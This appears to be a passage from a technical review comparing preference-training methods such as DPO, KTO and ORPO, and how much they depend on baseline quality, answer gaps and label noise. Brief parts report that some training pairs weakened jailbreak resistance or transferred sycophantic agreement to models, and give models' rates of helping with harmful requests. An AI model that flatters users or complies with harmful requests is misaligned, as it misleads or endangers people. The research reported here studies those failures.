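Raising the quality of the chosen answers from low to best added 10.7 points, while lowering the quality of the rejected answers from high to worst added 2.9. On Open Assistant 2, the same changes added 5.7 and 1.3 points.

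Improving the chosen answers while keeping the rejected answers the same also widens the gap, so the last rows alone cannot show whether the better answers or the wider gap helped. Comparing rows with different rejected tiers is more informative. The best/low and low/worst pairs have similar gaps, but the best/low pairs scored almost nine points higher. The best/high pairs also outscored the high/worst pairs, even though their gap was less than half as large.

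Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback to separate the two factors.

| Chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

With a gap of about 3.5 between the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, raising the chosen answers' reward from −5.15 to −2.98 added 8.7 points, or four points per unit of reward. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers the same added less than one point per unit.

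Chosen quality had a much smaller effect on most other tests. GSM8K scores for these six datasets ranged only from 78.0 to 81.3, compared with 76.8 before DPO. The reward model that defined quality may also reward some of the same features as the AlpacaEval judge, which would exaggerate the effect on that test. Poor chosen answers could still lower scores substantially. On IFEval, which tests following explicit instructions, the low/worst pairs from Open Assistant 2 lowered the score from 74.3 to 66.5, while the best/worst pairs lowered it only to 72.3.

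Adding answers from the starting model helped most when the other chosen answers were good. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the pairs with new ones that included the best of eight answers sampled from the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. This raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5% to 39.4% for data with best-tier chosen answers, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% for data with weaker ones.

### Whether chosen answers set a ceiling

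Pan and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the importance of chosen answers. Suppose that chosen answers come from a distribution π_w and rejected answers come independently from π_l. Answer *a* then appears as the winner over answer *b* with probability π_w(a)π_l(b), and as the loser with probability π_w(b)π_l(a). As with repeated labels on a single pair, DPO's best margin is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, divided by β. One model gives every pair its best margin:

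π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [π_w(y) / π_l(y)]^(1/β)

DPO therefore makes an answer more common if it appears more often among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. If β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, π_ref and π_l cancel, and the trained model reproduces the distribution of the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues infer that the chosen answers limit what DPO can achieve, and that the exact mix of rejected answers often matters little. Two sets of rejected answers that differ only where chosen answers are rare give similar ratios of chosen to rejected frequency for the common chosen answers.

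However, this limit does not hold in general. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and 10% of the chosen answers and 5% of the rejected answers are correct. If all wrong answers count as one, the formula gives a trained model that is correct 58% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the value in these experiments, the ratio of an answer's frequency among the chosen answers to its frequency among the rejected ones is raised to the tenth power, and the model is correct more than 99% of the time. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula that suggests a ceiling also allows a model to become far better than its chosen answers, as long as correct answers are more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones.

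The case for the ceiling is stronger when the rejected answers are fresh samples from the model in training. A small β keeps the weight on every pair close to one half. The average push on the model's own samples is then zero, because its probabilities must add up to one. That leaves only the upward push on the chosen answers and a weak pull towards the reference, so DPO becomes almost the same as SFT. DPO should then depend on the chosen answers about as heavily as ORPO does.

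Pan and colleagues tested this prediction with the best-tier answers. With UltraFeedback data, SFT alone scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval and DPO with fresh rejected answers scored 37.6%. With Open Assistant 2 data, the scores were 18.7% and 19.0%. SFT on the best-tier UltraFeedback answers nearly tripled the starting model's score, so those answers must have been much better than the model's own, at least as judged by AlpacaEval.

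### How often good answers appear

A good answer also has to appear often enough to affect training. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) calculate how much one step of DPO changes an answer's log-ratio. The change is proportional to the answer's frequency in the data and to the difference between its true win rate and the win rate that the current margins imply.

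At the start of training, the implied win rate is 50% for every answer. If "Canberra" actually beats its opponents 80% of the time, its actual win rate is 30 percentage points above the implied one, whatever the baseline. But the size of the update also depends on how often the baseline writes "Canberra". The update is eight times as large for a baseline that writes it in 40% of its samples as for one that writes it in 5%, and it is zero for a baseline that never writes it.

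This result assumes that each answer's probability is independent of the others. Kim and colleagues tested it on a language model with a single preference pair. The chosen answer and an answer similar to it became more likely, the rejected answer became less likely, and the probabilities of unrelated answers barely changed. With a whole dataset, these effects on other answers added up, and many chosen answers became less likely, as in the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues studied.

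To remove such side effects, Kim and colleagues built a much simpler model in which each prompt is a list of numbers and each answer is a single number. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the prompt. The model has its own weights, and its answers vary around its own weighted sum with standard deviation σ. An answer's reward falls with the square of its error. Developers run DPO, sample new pairs from the result, make it the new reference and repeat. If every answer has some chance of appearing and each round reaches its optimum, the share of the model's original error that remains after *t* rounds is

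β / (β + 2tσ₀²)

where σ₀ is the starting standard deviation. With β = 0.1 and σ₀ = 1, less than 5% of the error remains after one round. With σ₀ = 0.1, 83% remains after one round and a third after ten. A baseline that gives varied wrong answers can therefore recover quickly, but one that keeps giving nearly the same wrong answer recovers slowly.

Kim and colleagues then compared pairs of ordinary samples with pairs in which one answer is the best of K samples. The average distance between the two answers, measured in units of σ, limits the size of the gradient. Their formula gives 1.13 for two ordinary samples, but they compare best-of-K sampling with half that value, which overstates its benefit. If the model is nearly right, the best of many samples lies near the middle of the model's range, and the distance falls to about 0.80. If the model is far off, the best sample lies at the edge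 of the range nearest the truth. With four samples, the distance is then 1.30, only 15% more than for ordinary pairs. Picking the best answer therefore strengthens the signal for a badly biased model, but a large improvement takes many samples.

They also tried the idea on Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They sampled new answers to UltraFeedback prompts from the model and replaced the dataset's chosen answers with the ones a reward model picked as best. After DPO, this model won 52.7% of comparisons against a model trained on the original pairs. A second round, using samples from the improved model, produced a model that won 52.1% against the first-round model and 58.6% against the model trained on the original pairs. These gains are modest, and the second-round model also had an extra stage of DPO, so better data may not account for all of its lead. Still, the experiment shows that a reasonably capable baseline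 can supply useful chosen answers for its own training if a good reward model selects them.

### Gains from two weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that preference training doesn't need good chosen answers. The paper proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when neither is better than what the model already writes.

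To test this, they took about 265,000 prompts from the preference data for Tülu 3 and generated new pairs of answers with small models. They always marked the larger model's answer as preferred, without using a judge. The table gives average scores on eleven benchmarks, with each small model's own score in brackets.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
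| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (55.5) | Llama 3.2 1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (57.5) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The original data contained answers from much larger models, and GPT-4o had picked the best of them. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o gave the original chosen answers an average of 4.44 and those from Qwen 2.5 3B an average of 3.98. The weaker pairs nevertheless produced an equally good model. They also worked for another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose average rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the weaker pairs and to 54.8 with its original preference data.

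Geng and colleagues removed answers by stronger models from UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the weaker answers that remained. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, SFT lowered the average from 57.8 to 54.0 and DPO raised it to 59.0.

An experiment with bold headings shows how a model can go beyond its examples. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both answers resulted in 6.1. The model had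 learned from DPO that more headings were better, but the pairs did not show how many were enough. Going beyond the examples is welcome for a quality such as correctness, but it can ruin the answers when the quality is length or formatting.

Geng and colleagues also varied the size of the gap, using all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen answers also helped, but only until they roughly matched the starting model's level. The Qwen 2.5 1.5B answers were well below that level and produced a smaller gain than expected from their gap alone.

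Their mathematical explanation uses simple classifiers. A student learns to prefer a stronger teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's, which moves it towards the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one. On average, the difference between the teachers points towards the correct classifier, even if both are less accurate than the student. The teachers' errors can interfere, but they rarely align with the student's errors when the classifiers have many dimensions. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs to improve the student.

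This guarantee assumes that the teachers are drawn at random, so it does not cover a baseline in which the student writes the chosen answers. The errors in those answers match the student's own exactly. Under the same condition for improvement, training then helps only if the weaker teacher shares enough of those errors. If the weaker teacher's errors are unrelated, moving the student away from that teacher removes more correct knowledge than mistakes.

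Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This raised its average score slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3, even though no chosen answer was better than what the model could already write. SFT on the model's own answers lowered the average to 62.7.

### Gaps that do not help

Training on pairs of answers that differ in quality does not always improve a model. In the Qwen experiment, Tülu-3-8B-SFT got worse when the preferred answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. During training, it became less likely to produce either answer. Geng and colleagues suggest that it was learning to avoid rejected answers that were much better than its own. A weak starting model could often have this problem if developers train it on pairs from two strong models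 of similar ability.

A larger model may also be better at some things and worse at others. Qwen 2.5 3B beats the 1.5B model on most benchmarks but is less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It averaged 57.6 for resistance on three jailbreak tests, compared with 71.1 for the 1.5B model. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs in which the 3B model's answer was labelled as preferred raised its general score by six points but lowered its jailbreak resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. The same labels gave a positive alignment direction for mathematics and a negative one for jailbreak resistance.

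The gap explains only part of that fall. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered resistance, to 79.1, and so did pairs from the two Llama models, even though the larger Llama was more resistant. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets share, caused the declines. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) later reported that pairs on neutral subjects can also pass on a tendency to agree with users. A developer who chooses answers by the model that wrote them may therefore transfer unintended habits.

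The method is nevertheless now common practice. *Olmo 3* (2025) used it for its reasoning models, with the Qwen 3 pairs that Lambert describes. It reports consistent gains from SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and finds that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after SFT.

In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO on the same Olmo 3 pairs at first left the model less accurate than its SFT version. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and its training includes mechanisms that spread the tokens evenly among them. The developers had set these mechanisms for the higher learning rates of earlier stages. When they switched the mechanisms off, DPO made the answers more helpful and preserved the model's reasoning. They did not see the problem when they applied the same recipe to an ordinary dense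 model, so the pairs probably did not cause it.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a mixed preference dataset raised the average score of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct by 3.18 points. Training on answers from Qwen 3 models, with the 4B or 32B model's answers preferred to the 0.6B model's, raised it by only 0.15 and 0.17 points. The same two pairings added only 0.46 and 0.67 points to OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which the mixed dataset was designed, so the starting model does not fully explain the small gains. In other runs, the average change ranged from −1.02 to +1.64 points.

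Two fixed generators differ in style as well as quality, and the difference in style may be easier to learn. The starting models were also much smaller than Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggested that small models make less use of direct comparisons, which could partly explain the result here. If so, delta learning may work least well for developers whose baseline is weak because the pretrained model is small.

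### How far the results conflict

The two main studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Pan and colleagues found that training on even their worst chosen answers, the low tier from Open Assistant 2, raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7% to 15.2%, so some improvement was possible without good chosen answers. Geng and colleagues found that chosen answers well below the starting model's level reduced the gain. Both found that widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers eventually adds little.

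The studies use different tests, which accounts for some of the remaining difference between their results. Most of the evidence that the quality of the chosen answers matters comes from AlpacaEval, which is only one of the eleven benchmarks that Geng and colleagues average. AlpacaEval scores also varied widely in their experiments, from 15.8% with answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 36.1% with answers from Qwen 2.5 3B.

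The two studies' results still differ for chosen answers that are better than the starting model's own. Pan and colleagues found that such answers kept raising the AlpacaEval score. Geng and colleagues found little further gain, and the model trained on the original Tülu 3 data scored lower on AlpacaEval (32.8%) than the one trained on pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B, even though the Tülu 3 data had better chosen answers.

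This may be because the studies obtained better answers in different ways. Pan and colleagues let a reward model pick from five answers to each prompt, so their better answers had more of whatever that model rewards. Geng and colleagues changed which model wrote the answers and kept every answer. The studies also measured quality on different scales, so we can't tell whether the quality gaps in Pan and colleagues' data were already so wide that widening them further would make no difference. Rating both sets of answers with the same judge would settle this.

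### Reversed labels

The gap between two answers helps only if the labels usually identify the better one. Geng and colleagues checked their rule of preferring the larger model's answer against GPT-4o, which agreed on 80.5% of the pairs. When they trained on GPT-4o's labels, the average score was 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels. If every pair has a right answer, at least one set of labels must be wrong on at least about 10% of the pairs, because the two sets disagree on almost a fifth of them. Errors at that rate therefore made little difference to the score.

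Reversing all the labels trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer the smaller model's answers to its own, and its average fell from 63.9 to 63.2. With the correct labels, the average rose by 0.4 points. If the effect changed linearly with the share of reversed labels, the gain would disappear with about 36% of them reversed, but this estimate is very rough because both changes are smaller than a point.

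If label errors are random, the mathematics of the losses implies that training stops helping when 50% of the labels are wrong. Consistent with this, Nishimori and colleagues found that reversing 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by only about five percentage points. But they compared the trained models with reference answers rather than with the starting model, so their figures do not show the error rate at which training stops helping.

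These experiments do not show how the four methods rank against each other. Geng and colleagues used only DPO in their reversal tests, and Pan and colleagues and Kim and colleagues also used DPO for their preference training. Nishimori and colleagues compared DPO with a sigmoid loss that is related to KTO but not identical to it.

SFT on the weak UltraFeedback answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 7.8 points, so ORPO with a small λ, which is close to SFT, would probably make the model worse on pairs that improve it under DPO. The lack of a reference model would not be the cause, because SimPO has neither a reference model nor a supervised term, and it raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average by 5.2 points in Geng and colleagues' experiments, compared with 6.2 for DPO. IPO's fixed target should limit overshoot like that seen with the bold headings, but it would also limit useful gains. KTO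 starts in the same direction as DPO, so it should be able to learn from the same gap at first.

### Weak answers from a strong model's point of view

None of the three 2025 studies trained a weak baseline on its own answers. Geng and colleagues trained a stronger model on answers written by weak models. Pan and colleagues took most of their answers from other models, and at most 20% of their pairs included samples from the starting model. Kim and colleagues used the starting model's own samples, but that model was already capable and a reward model picked the best samples. The 2026 study of delta learning instead trained small models with chosen answers from much larger models.

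A weak baseline that writes its own pairs would probably do poorly on both factors these studies tested. In the four-candidate example, most of its chosen answers were wrong, and the gap in quality between them and the rejected answers was small. Its pairs would therefore be worse than a strong baseline's, whichever factor matters more. A developer could widen the gap by taking the rejected answers from an even weaker model, but that would not improve the chosen ones.

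## Comparisons of the four methods in applied tasks

Applied studies usually compare preference methods to find the best one for a particular task. Researchers keep the model and data the same, change the loss, and report a score for each method. The ranking holds for that model and data, but it rarely shows how much a method depends on its baseline, because few of these studies repeat the training from a weaker model or with worse answers.

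The ranking also depends on how carefully the researchers tuned each method. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO on raw Llama worked best at a learning rate ten times the highest that suited DPO on fine-tuned models. If a study uses the same rate for every method, or searches thoroughly for the best rate for only one, its ranking partly reflects the choice of settings.

### When the chosen answers are known to be correct

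*PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) compared all four methods on school mathematics. The baseline was Falcon2-11B, an open model from 2024, after three passes of SFT on the worked solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The preference pairs were built from these same solutions rather than from the baseline's own outputs. In each pair, the chosen answer was the correct next step in a solution, and the rejected answer was the same step with random digits, so "48/2 = 24" might become "32/4 = 19".

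Lahlou and colleagues tuned DPO the most, searching over its optimizer, learning rate, number of passes and β. For IPO and KTO, they searched only over β and reused DPO's other settings. For ORPO, they tried six values of λ and three learning rates. They compared settings by accuracy on GSM8K's test problems, which they also used for the final scores. This inflates every method's score, and probably DPO's most.

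| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.7% |
| SFT | 55.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 58.9% |
| SFT, then IPO | 56.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 55.4% |
| SFT, then KTO | 54.6% |

With 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. DPO's lead over KTO is larger than chance would usually produce, but the order of the other three methods could easily be due to chance. The result is consistent with the claim that DPO works well with reliable chosen answers, but it can't show that DPO needs them, because no run used unreliable ones.

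A second experiment shows that correct chosen answers are not enough. Lahlou and colleagues kept the chosen steps but took the rejected steps from other models, again randomizing the digits so that a correct step would not be labeled as rejected.

| Source of the rejected steps | One per chosen step | Three per chosen step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step with random digits | 58.9% | 59.3% |
| Llama-7B | 56.1% | 54.5% |
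| Falcon2-11B after DPO | 55.7% | – |
| Gemma-2B-it | 53.7% | 51.4% |

DPO with three rejected steps from Gemma-2B-it, the smallest of these models, left Falcon four points below its SFT score. One possible reason is that a small model's steps also differ from the correct ones in wording and length, so DPO can widen the margin by learning to avoid that style without learning any arithmetic. DPO cannot do this when the rejected and correct steps differ only in their digits.

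*Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) used a teacher's corrections as the chosen answers and the model's own attempts as the rejected ones. The task was ALFWorld, a text game in which a model carries out household jobs such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The baseline, Llama3-8B after SFT on demonstrations, solved about two-thirds of the games. It then played the training games, and where it failed, the teacher, GPT-4o, rewrote its reasoning and its next action. GPT-4o had access to information hidden from the player, including where the objects were.

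Choudhury and Sodhi used SFT as their default way of learning from the corrections. For comparison, they ran one round of DPO with two values of β, and one round of KTO with the weight on undesirable answers set to zero.

| Training | Games in new rooms | Games in familiar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.7% | 68.6% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 71.6% | 74.3% |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 70.9% | 74.3% |
| KTO, no undesirable answers | 88.1% | 87.1% |
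| SFT | 91.0% | 96.4% |

That KTO setting is close to SFT. With λ_U at zero, the model's own attempts drop out of the loss, and training only raises the probability of the teacher's corrections. Every correction starts with the same weight, so the first step differs from an SFT step only in size. Later, KTO gives less weight to corrections the model has already learned. At β = 0.1, a correction whose log-probability has risen 20 above the reference point gets 42% of its original weight, while SFT keeps it at full weight.

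Choudhury and Sodhi chose this setting to find out why DPO had gained so little. They suspected that SFT uses the corrections more aggressively, because it treats each one as better than every alternative. The KTO result supports this explanation. DPO can widen the margin by making the model's own attempt less likely, but a model that has learned not to open the first drawer still has dozens of other actions to try, whereas SFT trains it directly on the one to choose.

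The comparison between SFT and DPO is not entirely fair, because the published algorithm trains SFT on all the data collected so far and DPO only on the latest corrections. If KTO also used only the latest corrections, its high score suggests that the extra data was not the main reason for the gap between SFT and DPO. That score is not evidence that ordinary KTO beats DPO, because ordinary KTO also learns from undesirable answers and was not tested here. DPO's gain in new rooms is about eight games out of 134, which could be luck.

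Another of their experiments shows that training on a correct chosen answer can still do harm if the model could not have worked that answer out. They wrote five versions of the teacher's instructions, each letting it use more of the hidden information in its corrections. After one round of training, the model solved 73.1% of the games with the most restrictive version, 91.0% with the middle one, and 5.2% with the most permissive one, which was far below the baseline. The corrections under the most permissive version named the right actions, but the teacher's reasoning referred to facts the player had no way of knowing, such as the exact location of a kettle.

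### ORPO after other fine-tuning

ORPO can replace SFT, but applied studies often start it from a fine-tuned model to keep the comparison with DPO simple.

Lahlou and colleagues' result for ORPO is hard to interpret for this reason. Their baseline had already trained on every chosen step three times, so the supervised term could add little. The best ORPO run used the smallest λ they tried, 0.001, and the smallest learning rate, 10⁻⁸, which is 800 times lower than DPO's. These settings changed the model least, and the resulting score differs from the SFT model's by less than one problem. The search also skipped from 8 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁶, so it would have missed any useful learning rate in between. They did not try ORPO on the pretrained model.

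ORPO did much worse in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained each of three public instruction-tuned models for one pass on UltraFeedback with several methods, though not IPO. GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers on MT-Bench.

| Model | Before | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.31 | 2.12 |
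| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.28 | 5.41 |

ORPO severely lowered the Llama model's scores in every subject on the test and clearly lowered the Qwen model's performance. Both drops are far too large to be chance, even though each score is based on only 80 answers. ORPO did no worse than DPO and KTO on the model with the lowest initial score, so the pattern is, if anything, the reverse of what would appear if ORPO depended on a strong starting model.

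Sinha and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged, with a learning rate ten times higher for ORPO (5 × 10⁻⁶) than for DPO and KTO (5 × 10⁻⁷). They report no search over these values. DPO and KTO moved the scores by at most 0.14 at the lower rate, so they may look safe only because they barely trained the models.

However, the higher learning rate doesn't convincingly explain ORPO's collapse. Lahlou and colleagues also used LoRA, and their DPO run improved Falcon at 8 × 10⁻⁶. The supervised term can't have lowered Llama's score to 2.12 by making it copy UltraFeedback's chosen answers, either. Raw Mistral-7B scored about 6 on MT-Bench after CPO training, which used the same dataset and a similar supervised term, although a different model judged that test. The ORPO runs may have had some other problem, such as a mistake in how the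 code formatted the prompts. Until someone repeats them at several learning rates, they are weak evidence about ORPO in general.

Sinha and colleagues mainly studied the models' internal representations. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones using the model's internal vectors. On Llama, the classifier was right 84.4% of the time before preference training, 95.8% after KTO, 80.3% after DPO and 78.6% after ORPO. They interpret this as a sign that KTO strengthens the model's representation of preferences and that DPO and ORPO distort it. But the classifier's accuracy did not track the quality of the answers. DPO lowered the accuracy and slightly raised the MT-Bench score, while KTO raised the accuracy by eleven points and left the MT-Bench score unchanged. A developer choosing a method for a weak baseline can't infer much from these figures.

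### Refusing harmful requests

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, started from LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, after SFT on ordinary instructions. This baseline's weakness was that its SFT data contained no safety examples. They then trained it with DPO, KTO and ORPO on about 20,000 pairs, roughly half of them from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. In each safety pair, one answer was safe and the other was not. The chosen answers were therefore not generated by the baseline, and the difference within each pair was clear.

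Training with each of the three methods took five passes through the data. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶ for DPO and KTO and 8 × 10⁻⁶ for ORPO, and β was 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for KTO. Janiak and colleagues tuned settings only for a reinforcement learning method included for comparison. A larger Llama model judged the answers, and it agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of safety judgments. The table shows how often each model gave harmful help, first on test prompts from the training dataset and then on two datasets not used in training.

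| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

All three methods improved on the baseline, but ORPO and KTO generalized much less to unfamiliar prompts. DPO refused at most 2.2% of harmless requests, so its low rates did not come from refusing everything. These results count against the claim that KTO and ORPO cope better with a weak baseline. They also contradict the prediction, derived from the mathematics of the losses, that ORPO would be the least sensitive to a weak starting point when the answers were good.

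Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO's supervised term causes the weakness, because SFT tends to generalize poorly to new kinds of prompt. This is plausible, since ORPO becomes ordinary SFT as its penalty approaches zero. But KTO has no supervised term and showed much the same weakness, so this can't be the whole explanation. The comparison also doesn't include SFT on the safe answers alone, which would test the explanation. The SFT model in the table was trained without safety data.

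KTO's higher β may have hurt its results. At β = 0.5, the weight of an answer in KTO's gradient falls to 7% of its initial value once the answer's log-ratio is 8 past the reference point. At DPO's β of 0.1, the margin between the two answers' log-ratios has to reach about 33 for the weight to fall as far, so each log-ratio has to move by more than 16 if they move equally. DPO therefore kept separating safe from unsafe answers long after KTO had nearly stopped. The gap might have been smaller if both had used the same β.

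ORPO's learning rate here was higher than in the run that ruined Llama-3.2-3B, but the model did not collapse. This is another reason to doubt that the learning rate alone caused the damage in that run.

### When the baseline writes its own pairs

Unlike the comparisons above, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) used the baseline to write both answers in each preference pair. The baselines were four sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, and each answered GSM8K's training problems. The SFT runs trained on GSM8K's correct solutions instead of the model's own answers. Every method used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and all the preference methods used a β of 0.1. SimPO, in the last row, is the variant of DPO with no reference model and no supervised term.

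| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |

Li describes a complete reversal of the ranking between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. SFT went from first to last and SimPO from last to first. DPO was two points behind KTO at the smaller size and nearly four ahead at the larger. But IPO beat KTO at all three sizes in the table, so that pair kept its order.

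The DPO result fits the claim, since DPO gained more than KTO from the stronger baseline, much as it gained more than ORPO from longer SFT in the flaw-detection study. The IPO result does not fit, because a method that needs a strong baseline should have trailed KTO in the smallest models. The differences are also small. KTO's score at 1.5 billion parameters varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so its lead over DPO there may be due to chance. Some repeated runs of the 7-billion-parameter model gave identical scores, but only because a software fault kept the random seed from changing the training. After fixing the fault, Li repeated the runs only at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

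A larger model is at once a better starting point, a better reference and a better source of answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these roles. The source of the answers probably contributes to the reversal between SFT and the preference methods. The dataset's solutions were much better than anything the small models could write. The largest model solved three-quarters of the test problems before any training, and it gained more from training on comparisons of its own answers than from imitating the dataset's. After SFT, it also wrote some correct answers in the wrong format, which lowered its score by 3.9 points.

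Format mattered even more for the 3-billion-parameter model. Before training, it scored 10.7% under the strict marking rule, which accepts an answer only in the expected form, and 62.9% under a looser one. DPO raised the strict score to 14.4%, KTO to 15.3%, and SFT to 18.4%. Its strict baseline was the lowest of the four, mainly because of how it formatted its answers. Li used this size to check whether LoRA, which only the largest model needed, had caused the reversal. SFT and DPO gave similar results with and without LoRA, but this model is poorly suited to detecting such an effect because it loses most of its marks on format.

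Formatting may also explain much of the ranking at 1.5 billion parameters. The scores of five training methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. SimPO ranked last on GSM8K and second on MATH. On general reasoning tests, the spread was 0.47 points.

In a separate experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, five times each. ORPO came first with 53.9%, compared with 49.8% for plain DPO. Li does not count this as a significant win, because the chance of so large a difference arising by luck was 1.3%, above the 0.26% threshold set for comparing 19 variants against DPO. That threshold is right for finding a winner among all the variants, but it is too strict for testing only whether ORPO beats DPO on a small model's own answers, where the result favours ORPO.

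This seems to contradict the prediction that ORPO suffers most from a weak model's answers, but that prediction concerns chosen answers that are wrong. If the chosen mathematics answers were the ones that reached the right result, as is usual when a program can check them, then even a weak model's chosen answers were correct, and copying them did no harm.

Li estimates that the choice of model size changes GSM8K scores by about 50 points, and the choice of preference loss by about one. The models behind the 50-point figure differ in far more than their suitability as a baseline. Even so, a developer with a weak model would probably gain more by replacing or improving it than by switching from DPO to KTO.

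Choudhury and Sodhi found that a model could write better chosen answers than it normally would when it was given hidden information. In a further test on ALFWorld, they replaced GPT-4o as the teacher with the baseline itself, Llama3-8B after SFT. It corrected its own attempts using the same hidden information GPT-4o had received, including where the objects were. Its success rate in new rooms rose from 65.7% to 82.1% after one round and 91.8% after two, which matched the best result with GPT-4o as the teacher. They warn that a weaker baseline might be unable to start improving this way. Before SFT on the demonstrations, the same Llama model had solved 0.7% of these games.

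## Tests of ways to work from a weak baseline

A developer who has to keep a weak baseline can still change the preference pairs or the loss. More SFT is the simplest fix if the baseline has had very little, but it doesn't fix a bad judge. A loss that compensates for reversed labels doesn't help if the data contain no correct answers. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on adequate baselines, so the results show whether a remedy corrects a particular fault, but not whether it is enough to fix a weak model.

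### Reversed labels

If a judge reverses a known share ε of the labels at random, the developer can subtract the expected effect of the errors from the loss. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this for DPO. If ℓ(u) = −log σ(βu) is DPO's loss at margin u, then

Robust DPO loss = [(1 − ε)ℓ(u) − εℓ(−u)] / (1 − 2ε)

The second term subtracts part of the loss the pair would have with the opposite label. Averaged over random errors, the result equals DPO's loss on correct labels. The push on the margin becomes

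Robust DPO push = β[σ(−βu) + ε/(1 − 2ε)]

This adds a constant to DPO's weight on every pair. Robust DPO therefore pushes harder in the wrong direction on reversed pairs, but the correct pairs get the same boost and outnumber them. At the start of training, when every margin is zero, the constant only makes the step larger, as a higher learning rate would. It matters more later, when it evens out the weights across pairs. With ε = 0.4 the constant is 2, so weights that range from 0 to 1 under DPO range from 2 to 3. A pair whose label strongly conflicts with the model's ranking can then get at most 1.5 times the weight of a pair the model has learned, so reversed pairs no longer dominate the later stages of training.

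Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested this with GPT-2-large, a small model fine-tuned on film reviews. The model generated four continuations of each review's opening, which gave six possible pairs. The researchers used a sentiment classifier to label the more positive continuation in each pair as preferred, and dropped pairs with nearly equal scores. They then reversed each label with 40% probability and trained for 1,000 steps.

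| Training | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, correct labels | 0.99 |
| DPO, 40% reversed | 0.88 |
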